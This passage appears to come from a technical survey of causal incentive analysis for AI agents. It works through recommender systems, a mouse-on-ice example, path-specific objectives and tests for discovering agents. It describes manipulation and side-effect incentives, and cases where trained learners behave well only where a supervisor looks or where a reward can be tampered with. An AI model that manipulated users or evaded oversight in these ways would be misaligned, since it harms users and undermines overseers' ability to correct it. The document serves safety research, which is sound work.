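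Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer could use this to get the right behaviour in both 2017 tasks by logging the chosen action in the whisky task and the executed action in the off-switch task. The method works only if the modification depends only on the state and what the policy does there, so it doesn't cover a supervisor who inspects the whole policy, as in the simulation task.

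## Reading incentives off the finished graph

Once every node has a label, an analyst can use the graph to work out what an optimal agent would have reason to learn, respond to or influence. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) defines four properties and proves a test for each that uses only the graph. All four describe policies that are optimal for the utility node as drawn, which training may not produce.

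One of their two running examples is a system that recommends posts. The decision D is which post to show. The user's original opinion O influences M, the system's model of that opinion. The system observes only M before it chooses. The post and the original opinion determine the user's influenced opinion O′. The post and O′ determine whether the user clicks, which is the utility U. The arrows are O → M, M → D, O → O′, D → O′, D → U and O′ → U.

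Suppose a political post gets a click with probability 0.6, but only because it shifts the user's opinion. Without that shift, the probability would be 0.4. An apolitical post does not shift the user's opinion and gets a click with probability 0.5, whatever that opinion is.

The figure of 0.6 is an average. Half of all users start out interested in politics and click on political posts with probability 0.8, and the other half click on them with probability 0.4. For users with a click history, M identifies the right group 90% of the time.

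### What the agent would learn and respond to

A variable has *value of information* if observing it before the decision D would raise the highest expected utility the agent can reach. An analyst can check this by comparing the best policy's expected utility with and without an arrow from the variable to D. The variable cannot be a descendant of D, because the arrow would then create a cycle.

With no information about users, the recommender does best by showing everyone political posts, which gives an average of 0.6. With M, it shows political posts to users in the interested group, who click with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76, and apolitical posts to the rest. Its average is then 0.63. If it could also observe the original opinion, O, its average would be 0.65. M therefore raises the average by 0.03, and O would raise it by another 0.02.

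To test a variable on the graph, the analyst adds the arrow and checks whether the variable is d-separated from the utility nodes downstream of D, given D and the agent's other observations. If it is, the variable fails, because knowing it cannot help the agent. An observation that fails is called *nonrequisite*, and some optimal policy ignores it. O passes because the path O → O′ → U stays open when M and D are known.

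A variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that some intervention on the variable would change the decision. To find possible response incentives, the analyst deletes the arrows into D from nonrequisite observations and looks for a directed path from the variable to D. In the recommender, no arrows need deleting, and the path O → M → D shows that the agent may respond to the user's original opinion without observing it directly.

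The other example in *Agent Incentives* shows that a variable can have one of the two properties without the other. A university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In this hypothetical population, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the student's education and so the grade, and gender affects none of these. Gender is nonrequisite, so there is no incentive to respond to it. Race has a response incentive through the school, but it has no value of information because it adds nothing to the prediction once the school is known.

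If the university hides the school from the system, the response incentive on race disappears, but race gains value of information, so the system would use race if it had access to it. Everitt and colleagues prove that a sensitive attribute has a response incentive exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, meaning that changing the attribute would change the decision in some cases.

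### What the agent would influence

A variable X has *value of control* if the agent could do better by choosing the rule for X as well as its own policy:

max E[U | π] < max E[U | π, g],

where the left side varies only π, and the right side also varies g, a new rule for X that uses the same parents. In other words, the analyst asks what the agent would gain if X became a free choice too. The test is whether a directed path runs from X to a utility node after the same deletions as before.

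Every node in the recommender's graph apart from D passes. An agent that could make all its users start out interested in politics would earn 0.8 instead of 0.63, and one that could perfect M would earn 0.65. But the recommender can't change what people thought before it acted. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always gain if its opponent resigned immediately, even if it had no way to make that happen.

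An *instrumental control incentive* requires the agent to have both a use for a change in X and a way to produce it. Let X_d be the value X would take if the agent made some other decision d. Let U(X_d) be the utility when X takes that value and everything else still follows the agent's actual decision. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X, given its observations, if there is a decision d for which

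E[U(X_d) | π*, observations] ≠ E[U | π*, observations]

for every optimal policy π*. The test is whether a directed path runs from D through X to a utility node.

For a new user on whom M has no data, the best choice is a political post, which is worth 0.6. If the user sees that post but has the opinion they would have had after an apolitical one, the click probability falls to 0.4, so the political post is worth showing partly because of its effect on the user's opinion. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses the same kind of path for intention, and proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility.

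| Node | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinion O | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Model of opinion M | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Influenced opinion O′ | not defined | no | yes | yes |
| Clicks U | not defined | no | yes | yes |

A "no" in the table means that the graph fails the test, so the property is absent whatever the probabilities are. A "yes" means only that some set of probabilities would produce the property, and the actual ones may not. For example, with the same arrows, a user might click on a political post with probability 0.6 whether or not their opinion had shifted, and the recommender would then have no incentive to shift it.

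### Changing the utility node

The designer can't easily stop posts from influencing opinions, but can change what the recommender is rewarded for. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it for *predicted* clicks, which a separately trained model calculates from the user's original opinion. For the new user, a political post now scores 0.4 and an apolitical one 0.5, so the agent shows the apolitical post. The actual click rate falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

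No directed path now runs from the decision through O′ to the utility, so the instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion is gone. The agent still has an incentive to control predicted clicks, which gives it a reason to choose posts the user would like anyway.

The graph still has an arrow from the post to the user's opinion. Suppose that, if their opinions had not shifted, interested users would click on political posts with probability 0.6 and other users with probability 0.2. A political post for a user M marks as interested then scores 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56. The redesigned agent shows the post, and the user's opinion shifts as a side effect.

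Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, calls this kind of side effect an *impact incentive*. A variable has one when every optimal policy changes it from what it would have been under some baseline policy, whether or not the change helps the agent. The test is only that the variable and a utility node are both descendants of the decision. The user's opinion passes this test under either objective.

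One remedy is an impact measure, a penalty for moving the variable away from its baseline. With a penalty of 0.1 for each shifted opinion, the value of the political post falls to 0.46 and the agent switches to the apolitical one. The penalty also adds a path from the post through the opinion to the utility, so the agent again has an instrumental control incentive on the opinion, this time to keep it at its baseline. Carey recommends this where the designer knows how the variable should behave and wants the agent to protect it from others, such as political content creators. Otherwise it may be better to let users develop new interests.

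### Relabelling the other nodes

So far, clicking has been a chance node with fixed probabilities. An analyst can instead make it the user's decision node, and the user then needs a utility node too. Suppose the user can block clicks on political posts in advance, and values a click on an apolitical post at 1 and on a political one at −1. Without the block, a recommender that maximizes actual clicks shows a political post, and the user's expected utility is −0.6. With the block, the recommender can expect more clicks from an apolitical post, and the user's expected utility is 0.5.

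The recommender now behaves like the redesigned one, although its objective is still to maximize actual clicks. The path through the user's opinion remains in the graph, but the recommender no longer gains anything by shifting that opinion. An analyst who kept the user as a chance node with the old probabilities would have predicted that the recommender would show political posts.

The theorems in *Agent Incentives* cover graphs with one decision node. Such graphs can represent supervised learning, bandit problems, and a Markov decision process in which the agent chooses a policy once. If there are several decisions, the analyst can leave one free and give the others fixed policies, which turns them into chance nodes. The incentives at the free decision may then depend on those fixed policies.

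A comment under *Counterfactual control incentives*, a 2021 post by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, gives a good example. A recommender suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. The user clicks on each cat post with probability 0.5. They click on the first panda post with probability 0.4, but after reading it they click on every later panda post. Five cat posts get 0.97 clicks on average, and five panda posts get 2.

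If the four later posts will be about cats, opening with a cat post is worth 0.97 and opening with a panda post is worth 0.78, and a new enthusiasm for pandas doesn't affect later clicks. If the later posts will be about pandas, opening with a panda post is worth 2 and opening with a cat post is worth 1.3. The first decision therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion of pandas only when the later posts will be about pandas.

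Carey deals with this by distinguishing incentives that exist under all policies for the other decisions, or all optimal ones, from those that exist under only some. For example, if two people each enter one digit of a lock whose combination is 9-9, the second digit matters only if the first is right. The single-decision tests can still rule out response, impact and instrumental control incentives. If the test for one of these fails when the other decisions are treated as chance nodes, that incentive is absent whatever policies the other decisions follow.

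*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) proves the first complete test for value of information in diagrams with several decisions. The test applies to soluble diagrams, roughly those in which an analyst can optimise the decisions one at a time in a suitable order. Carey extends part of the result to other diagrams but leaves a complete test open. One obstacle is that the choice made at an earlier decision can encode a fact, so a later decision no longer needs to observe that fact directly.

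The objective can also be a decision. Let G be the designer's choice between rewarding actual and predicted clicks, with arrows from G to the recommender's decision and to its utility. Suppose the designer values a click at 1 and a shifted opinion at −0.3. For the new user, rewarding actual clicks leads to a political post, worth 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 to the designer, while rewarding predicted clicks leads to an apolitical post, worth 0.5.

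In this graph, a path runs from G through the post and the user's opinion to the designer's utility, so the designer has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion. The designer acts on that incentive by building a recommender that has no such incentive itself. An incentive always belongs to a particular decision node. If G belonged to the recommender, the recommender would pick actual clicks, because 0.6 is more than 0.5.

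Relabelling can also hide an incentive without changing the system. Carey considers a Q-learning agent whose single decision affects the next state, which affects the reward. If the whole learner is the agent and the reward is its utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the next state. But an analyst could instead define the agent as only the part that picks the action with the highest estimate Q(s, a), and define its utility as that estimate. No path then runs from the action through the next state to the utility, so the incentive disappears.

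In the recommender, the estimates would be 0.6 for a political post and 0.5 for an apolitical one, so the part that compares them would pick the political post. Its estimate is higher only because earlier users' opinions shifted. The system exploits that shift just as it did before the graph was redrawn.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) studies a similar case, an actor-critic system, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts their rewards. When the graph treats the actor and critic as separate agents, neither has an incentive to manipulate the state. The paper proves that a coarser model, with a single reward-maximizing agent, is a valid abstraction of the two-agent model. In the coarser model, the agent does have that incentive. An analyst who finds no incentive in a detailed graph should therefore model the whole system as one agent before relying on the result.

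### When another variable stands in for the missing one

Armstrong and Gorman argue that a recommender rewarded for predicted clicks may still manipulate its users. In their example, a program chooses an opponent for a new player of a mobile game, and its reward is the amount the player then spends on a weapon. The player knows that a longsword and a flashier, more expensive sword are equally good. After losing to someone with the flashy sword, the player overrates it and buys one.

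Suppose the program's reward is instead what the player *would* have spent with their original ratings of the weapons. The program then predicts that the player would buy a longsword whichever opponent it picks, so picking the one with the flashy sword doesn't increase its predicted reward.

In another version of the example, an expensive mace replaces the flashy sword. The mace is as good as the longsword but needs different skills. A player who loses to a mace overrates maces and starts learning to use one. The longsword costs 5 and the mace costs 8. In the program's data, players with sword skills and accurate ratings spend 5, and players with mace skills and inflated ratings spend 8.

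The new objective depends on what a player with mace skills and *accurate* ratings would spend, and the data contain no such player. A predictor that attributes purchases to ratings predicts 5 and one that attributes them to skills predicts 8, though both fit the data perfectly. With the second predictor, the program keeps choosing the opponent with the mace.

The recommender can fail in the same way. If every user who saw a political post also changed their opinion, a predictor could attribute the extra clicks to the post itself and score it at 0.6 instead of 0.4. The agent would then show political posts as before. A larger dataset may include a few exceptions, but they are likely to be unusual people. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices which weapon is stronger and buys the mace for its looks. The program would then base its treatment of every player on this artist.

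In a reply, the team behind the incentives paper agreed that an agent can still influence a variable that has no control incentive. They had added "instrumental" to the name to make clear that it covers only influence as a means to utility, not side effects. Armstrong answered that the problem is worse than side effects, because an agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The team conceded that there might be subtleties there.

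The example does not contradict the theorem. In the mace graph, a path runs from the choice of opponent through the player's skills to the predicted spending, so the graph admits an incentive to control skills. The lack of an incentive to control ratings does not rule out manipulation of ratings, because the same action changes both skills and ratings. Carey and colleagues had warned in 2020 that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy.

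They had also suggested training the click predictor on users who had each seen only one post, so that earlier posts could not have changed their opinions. The commenter with the panda example replied that this would leave too little data. In practice, recommenders pool clicks from many users to model one user's opinion, which makes it hard to separate original opinions from influenced ones.

### Path-specific objectives

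Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalize the recommender's redesign into a method. They call part of the world's state *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Two examples are political beliefs and the program that computes an agent's reward. The method lets a designer remove the agent's incentive to control users' beliefs without specifying what those beliefs should be.

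The method scores each action by its effect on utility along only the permitted paths. It needs a default action ā and a policy π for the agent's later actions. The score of an action a is the utility the agent would get by taking a now and following π afterwards, if the delicate state developed as it would have after ā. No directed path then runs from the action through the delicate state, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on that state.

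If the default for the new user is an apolitical post, the opinion counts as unshifted whatever the agent shows, so a political post scores 0.4 and an apolitical one 0.5. If the default is a political post, the opinion always counts as shifted, so a political post scores 0.6 and an apolitical one 0.5. The agent has no incentive to control the opinion under either default, but the default determines which post it shows, so the designer has to choose the default as carefully as the reward.

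Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the delicate state: simulate a trusted policy, use a rule for how the state normally evolves, or freeze it at its present value. The state's value must not depend on the action being evaluated. Several designs from earlier sections use one of these methods. A reward-learning process with a fixed default policy simulates a policy, and an agent that scores the future by its current reward function freezes the state.

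In one example of the method, an agent has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but someone is standing on it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. If the person's position is treated as the delicate state and held fixed on the path, the short path looks useless to the agent, so it takes the long one.

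The agent takes the short path if the person ends up in the river for some other reason. When 10% of its actions are random, it sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then takes the short path, earning 1.43 on average. After subtracting a penalty of 11 for each push, it averages 0.9, while the ordinary agent, which pushes on purpose, averages −1.

Another test of the method used a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click become more likely to return, and the designers allow the system to encourage this. Every user also grows more interested in whatever the system shows them. Over 2,000 steps and 100 runs, all three versions of the method slowed the drift in users' preferences compared with ordinary training. They caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time.

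Preferences still drifted, though, and drifted somewhat even when recommendations were random. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition, which is that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. The state is not stable in their simulation, because an accurate recommender shows people more of what they already like.

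Farquhar and colleagues treat Armstrong and Gorman's objection as a problem of stability too. The posts that interest a user most, given their current views, may also be the posts that radicalise them. The agent would then push users towards extremism without any incentive to change their opinions. Farquhar and colleagues leave such side effects to future work. They note that stability is hard to prove, and that earlier methods of the same kind relied on it without saying so.

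### Carey's assessment

Carey considers the models successful at organising research. Researchers had treated worries about manipulated users, tampered rewards and self-fulfilling predictions separately, and the concept of instrumental control incentives let them describe all three in the same way. Path-specific objectives did the same for many of the proposed remedies. Carey claims only partial success in the design of real systems, since few researchers have turned the concepts into practical specifications.

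One reason is that a designer who applies a path-specific objective to a recommender needs either the system's own causal model of how it influences users or a good account of how users' preferences would develop without the system. Most leading AI systems did not use explicit causal models in 2024, and data on users can be expensive. A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt implies that an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes must have learned the causal structure of its environment. Carey replies that real systems don't cope with every change, and that any causal knowledge they have may be spread over millions of weights, where designers can't easily read it.

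The graph also shows whether an incentive can exist but not how strong it is. If political posts got clicks with probability 0.501 instead of 0.6, the arrows would be the same, and so would the recommender's choice for the new user. But a penalty of 0.01 for each shifted opinion would then change that choice, whereas at 0.6 the penalty would have to exceed 0.1.

The strength is also hard to measure. An experiment can establish that users click political posts with probability 0.6 and apolitical posts with probability 0.5. The figure of 0.4 is the click rate of users who saw a political post but hold the opinion they would have had after an apolitical one. If political posts always shift opinions, no such users exist, so no experiment can measure their click rate without further assumptions. Micah Carroll and colleagues have shown that an analyst can infer such figures from gradual changes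 in users' behaviour, under certain assumptions about how preferences change.

Carey advises starting from a particular safety problem and using incentive concepts where they help, rather than developing the concepts first and then looking for applications.

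## Checking the labels against a trained system

In the last section, the recommender's choice of post was a decision node because the modeller drew it as one. In a real system, a network's weights determine the post, and engineers chose the algorithm, data and reward function used to train the network. Calling the post a decision and the clicks a utility is then a claim about that system, which experiments can check.

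### Drawing the training run

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives every node in a graph a mechanism variable, an extra parent representing the node's rule. For a decision, the mechanism variable is the policy, and for any other node it is the parameters of the node's conditional distribution. The resulting *mechanised graph* can also have arrows from mechanism variables to policies, because agents choose their policies based on the rules for the other nodes.

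In most causal graphs, the rule that sets one variable doesn't depend on the rules that set the others. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of air temperature, which depends on altitude by the same physical law in every country, whatever its terrain. A policy, however, does depend on the other rules. If the greenhouse bed began to dry out twice as fast, its owner would want a controller that waters more often.

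In the graph of a trained system, the arrows into the policy π represent training. They come from the algorithm, the reward function and the training data, and the training environment has an arrow to the data. A trained policy is therefore evidence about the environment it was trained in. For example, a controller that waters every evening was probably trained on a bed that dries quickly. The earlier graphs could leave this connection out because they fixed π or optimised over it, which blocks the path from the training environment to the actions.

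The designer's free choices in this graph are the algorithm, the data and the reward function, and π is their effect. Hammond and colleagues describe how π depends on the other mechanism variables with a *rationality relation*, which lists the policies an agent might adopt for each setting of those variables. The list can contain several policies if the agent is indifferent between them, and it can include suboptimal policies if the agent settles for one that is good enough. For a trained system, the relation should list the policies the training run could produce.

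### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

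The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D). The squares are icy, so its final position (X) matches its choice with probability s = 0.75, and otherwise it slides the other way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability c = 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The utility (U) is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The causal graph is D → X → U.

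Going right wins with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left wins with probability 0.30. If an experimenter changes c to 0.1, the two figures swap. A mouse that learns of the change will go left and still win 70% of the time. In general, going right is better than going left by

(2s − 1)(2c − 1),

which is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 with the original numbers. Changing s to 0.25, so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, also makes left the better choice. If both numbers change, right is better again.

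The mouse's policy therefore responds to both s and c, so the mechanised graph has an arrow from each to π. To find out what the mouse wants, the experimenter has to disconnect parts of the graph. Suppose the mouse gets cheese half the time wherever it ends up. It then has no reason to respond to changes in s, which shows that its position matters to it only as a means of getting cheese. The cheese affects no other variable in the graph, so there is nothing to disconnect after it, and the policy still responds to c. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow like the one from c to π *terminal*.

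The experimenter also has to check that the mouse responds to c *because* of what its choice achieves. If the ice carries the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses, its choice doesn't affect its chance of getting cheese, so it should stop responding to c.

### The steps of the test and what they assume

For an unfamiliar system, Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into an algorithm:

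1. For each pair of variables, hold all the others fixed, change one of the pair and see whether the other responds. If so, draw an arrow. The mouse's graph has six variables, including mechanism variables, so there are 30 ordered pairs to check.
2. For each arrow from the mechanism of a node W to the mechanism of a node V, make W's children ignore W and see whether V's mechanism still responds. Then make V's children ignore V and see whether the response stops. If both happen, mark the arrow as terminal.
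3. Label a node a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Label every other node a chance node. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

If no mechanism responds to another, the algorithm finds no agents and returns an ordinary causal graph.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the correct graph under five assumptions. Each connected group of decisions and utilities must belong to exactly one agent. Every agent must act optimally in every situation after any change to the mechanisms. Agents must also break ties in a fixed order, because otherwise a mouse on ice with s = 0.5 might switch sides for no reason, which would look like a response. Only decisions may have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows. Finally, the experimenter must be able to make each node follow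 any deterministic function of its parents. With weaker assumptions, the algorithm still finds decisions whose policies respond to the available experiments, but it may mislabel other nodes as decisions.

A trained system may not behave optimally, so its causal graph may differ from an optimal agent's. Kenton and colleagues apply the test to an agent whose actions a human can override. An optimal agent takes the override rule into account, so their graph has an arrow from that rule to the policy. But Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning converges to the same values whatever the override rule is, so experiments on a Q-learner would not show this arrow. The action would still count as a decision, because the policy responds to changes in the reward.

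The first assumption can fail too. If a person and a robot share the same utility, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the algorithm labels them as one agent. The algorithm also mislabels graphs in which one agent's decision affects only a second agent's utility, while the second agent's decision affects both utilities. The first agent's policy may still affect its own utility by influencing the second agent's policy, much as a policy influences the predictor in Newcomb's problem. The assumptions rule out strategies that use this influence, so the algorithm labels the first agent's decision and utility as chance nodes. Kenton and colleagues leave open which learning agents would use it.

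### Frozen policies and what made them

Suppose the mouse is a program. Its engineers trained it with the cheese usually on the right, then froze its weights. If someone moves the cheese, the program still goes right and wins 30% of the time. Its policy doesn't respond to the change, so it fails the test, and its move is a chance node with a fixed distribution. If the experiment includes retraining the program after each change, the policy does respond, and the agent is then the training process together with the policy it produces.

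Kenton and colleagues say the same about a thermostat. If someone replaced the heater with a device that cools the room, the existing thermostat would keep switching it at the wrong times. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently had they known about the device, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

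Almost any well-designed tool passes the test if the system includes the tool's makers. Running the test both with and without the creation process is more informative, because comparing the results shows where the adaptation happens. The two versions also suit different questions. An engineer choosing a reward function should include training, because they need to know which policy it will produce. Someone who wants to know what an installed copy will do tomorrow should usually leave retraining out.

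A system can also learn after its engineers freeze its weights. The controller described two sections earlier learned from a week of readings without changing its policy, because that policy specified how to respond to every history. Kenton and colleagues instead let the mouse play many episodes and define its policy as the rule it follows in a single episode after it has finished learning. They illustrate this with a bandit problem played twice, where the policy in the second round depends on the first round's result. If the modeller leaves out the first round's action and reward and merges the two rounds' mechanisms, the graph has a direct arrow from the rule for rewards to the policy.

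The same learner's policy is therefore fixed when defined over its whole history, but changes when defined over single episodes. A program with frozen weights and a memory could follow the rule "go to the side where the cheese has been most often lately". If someone moved the cheese to the left, the program would soon start going left and pass the test without retraining.

### Interventions before and after the policy is set

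Hammond and colleagues distinguish *pre-policy* interventions, which happen before agents choose their policies, from *post-policy* interventions, which happen afterwards. If someone moves the cheese before the mouse chooses its policy, and the mouse knows, the mouse wins 70% of the time, compared with 30% if the cheese is moved afterwards. To calculate the effect of a pre-policy intervention, the analyst changes the model and then works out the agents' policies, and reverses the order for a post-policy intervention.

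In a mechanised graph, a pre-policy intervention sets a mechanism variable, so it can affect the policies. In training, this corresponds to a change that is present in every episode. A post-policy intervention acts on an ordinary node and does not affect the policies. It corresponds to a change in a single episode after learning has finished.

Whether a supervisor is present during training or added afterward can reverse the result of a safety test. In Langlois and Everitt's supervision task, the best policy without a supervisor is to choose reality and exploit the flaw in the reward function everywhere, for an average reward of 2.8. Adding the supervisor after training would cut this to −2.6, so the supervision would seem to work. But an evolution strategy that trained with the supervisor present learned to behave well only where the supervisor looked, and earned 2.7. Testing a safeguard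 on a frozen model therefore doesn't show what the model will learn to do if training continues with the safeguard in place.

Observing a policy also tells an analyst more than observing an action. In an example by Hammond and colleagues, a worker who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university. A hiring system sees this choice, but not the worker's temperament, and decides whether to offer a job. When each responds optimally to the other, there are three kinds of outcome:

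- The worker never goes to university, and expects a utility of 5.
- A lazy worker never goes and a hard-working one goes half the time, for an expected utility of 4.
- The worker always goes, and expects 3.5.

If the analyst sees the worker at university, that rules out the first outcome, so the worker's expected utility is either 4 or 3.5. If the analyst learns that the worker's *policy* is always to go, only the third outcome remains, so the expected utility is 3.5.

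Suppose the government instead assigns university places by lottery. If the lottery is introduced after the policies are set, the hiring system still treats a degree as it did before. If the lottery is announced to everyone in advance, the hiring system can adjust to the fact that a degree no longer indicates temperament. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the distinction to cases where each agent sees only some of the interventions. For example, the lottery may be revealed to the worker but not to the hiring system.

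### When training connects parts of the graph

Kenton and colleagues use their test to question the redesigned recommender from the last section. Its reward is *predicted* clicks, and its graph shows no incentive to control opinions. But developers usually train a click predictor on past users' clicks, which depended on how posts had changed people's opinions.

As described earlier, such a predictor can score a political post at 0.6 instead of 0.4, so the recommender still prefers it to an apolitical post, which scores 0.5. If people became harder to sway, a predictor retrained on new data would score the political post at 0.4, and the recommender would switch to the apolitical one. Its policy therefore responds to how posts influence opinions. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as influencing people in a goal-directed way.

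The original graph is correct if the way the developers obtain the predictor doesn't depend on how posts sway users, and Kenton and colleagues think this was the intended setup. Only the mechanised graph shows whether this condition holds, because the ordinary graph is the same either way. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an analyst can rely on the graphical incentive tests only if the mechanisms of all non-decision nodes have no incoming arrows.

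The test can also reveal a missing agent. In the actor-critic system from the last section, experiments would show that the actor's policy, like the critic's, responds to its own objective, so the correct detailed graph has two agents. A plausible but incorrect graph treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as a fixed mechanism that follows the critic's output. That graph implies that the system isn't choosing actions to influence the state, when in fact it is.

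### Hidden incentives in a myopic learner

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that changing the training method can change what a learner pursues, even if its reward stays the same. *Auto-induced distributional shift* occurs when an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it receives later. For example, a news recommender that predicts clicks can become more accurate by driving away readers who are hard to predict.

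An incentive is *present* if a behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is *revealed* if the learner would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and otherwise it is *hidden*. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it adopts the behaviour. The graphical tests in the previous section check only whether an incentive is present.

In their main reinforcement learning test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. The rewards are as follows.

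| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more immediately but lowers the next round's reward by 1. Always cooperating therefore earns 0 per round, while always defecting earns −0.5. Cooperation stands for changing the environment to gain a later reward, which the designers do not want. They set the agent's objective to maximizing only its immediate reward, so it should always defect.

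An ordinary policy-gradient learner nearly always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the agents often learned to cooperate. One likely reason is that the outer selection process is affected by benefits that arrive too late to count in the individual learner's objective.

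Q-learning sometimes failed even without this outer process. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, and it kept doing so in much longer runs. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so its records associate cooperation with the better rewards. The one-boxing learner that never settled, discussed earlier, had a similar problem. To get this result, however, the researchers had to give the agent an artificial first memory and fix its starting state. Without these changes, it always learned to defect.

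The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner benefits from its cooperation. With swapping, none of the Q-learning runs ended up mostly cooperating. Swapping also greatly reduced cooperation under population-based training, though the rate still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions more accurate, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the user base usually shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change than training without it when accuracy was above 60%, and less when accuracy was below that. Context swapping didn't help here, possibly because the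 copies of the environment drifted apart and needed different recommendations.

The simulation assumes that articles change users' interests, so it shows what a training method does with that influence but not how strong the influence is in reality. Two years later, Farquhar and colleagues changed the recommender's objective instead, which slowed the drift but did not stop it.

A modeller who knew only the reward and the instruction to ignore the future would draw a utility node only for the present round. Kenton and colleagues' test could catch this error. The modeller would stop the last action from affecting the next reward, retrain the system, and see whether the policy changes. A myopic learner would defect before and after this change, but one that had learned to cooperate for the later reward should switch to defecting.

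### Reward and the learned goal

A broader objection is that a policy can earn high reward without having reward as its goal. During training, the algorithm uses reward to adjust the weights, which reinforces whatever computations led to rewarded actions. Those computations may track something other than reward, so an analyst who labels reward as the trained policy's utility may mispredict its behaviour.

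Suppose the mouse can see the cheese before it moves, and in training the cheese is always on the right. One policy goes to the cheese and another always goes right. Both win 75% of the time, so the reward doesn't favour either in training. If someone moves the cheese to the left after training, the first policy still wins 75% of the time, but the second wins only 25%.

Training can include enough variety to separate the two policies. If the cheese is on the left in 10% of training episodes, the policy that follows it still wins 75% of the time, while the one that always goes right wins 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70%. A perfect optimiser would select the first, but because the difference is only five percentage points, a short training run or a small network might produce the simpler rule.

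Another reply is that incentive analysis describes what training selects for, not what the finished policy represents internally. If the system includes the training process, reward is a utility under Kenton and colleagues' test, because retraining with a different reward leads to a different policy. This supports using reward to predict the outcome of training. It doesn't establish the goal of a frozen policy, because retraining could produce a new policy even if the old one always moved to the right.

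To learn what a frozen policy pursues, an experimenter has to change its situation, without retraining it, so that the possible goals lead to different behavior. Moving the cheese distinguishes "get the cheese" from "go right", but it doesn't distinguish "get the cheese" from "make the reward counter go up", because those two goals always coincide unless the mouse can reach the counter. Experimenters may therefore not know whether a policy would tamper with its reward until it has a chance to do so.

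### What a robust agent must have learned

A frozen policy that works well in many changed environments passes Kenton and colleagues' test without retraining. Richens and Everitt's theorem from the last section, published in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), applies to such agents. If the range of changes is wide enough, they must have learned a causal model of how their data arise, whatever their architecture or training.

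The mouse's behaviour can reveal such a model. Suppose an experimenter offers the mouse a bonus for going left and gradually raises it. A mouse that always chooses optimally will switch when the bonus reaches 0.4, the advantage of going right. An observer who knows that c is 0.9 can solve (2s − 1) × 0.8 = 0.4 to find that s is 0.75. The observer learned how slippery the ice is only from the mouse's choices, so the mouse's policy must contain that information.

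*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that can pursue many different goals and gives an algorithm for recovering their world models. It suggests that developers could use these models to debug an agent's behaviour. It also notes that different abilities, such as handling new tasks or new environments, provably require different amounts of causal knowledge.

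The result doesn't cover every successful agent, since the same paper proves that an optimal myopic agent need not learn the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Going right is best whenever s and c are both above 0.5, so a mouse that only faces such conditions can act perfectly without knowing the exact values of s and c. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) continues this line of work with selection theorems for robust decisions under uncertainty. Selection theorems show what an agent must be like if it performs well.

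These results make it more plausible to treat a general system's outputs as decisions without including its training in the graph. They provide less evidence about its utility node. *Robust agents learn causal world models* points out that someone can use the same causal model to find policies for any objective defined on the environment's variables. Two mice with identical knowledge of the ice could therefore have opposite goals.

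### Labels that depend on the choice of variables

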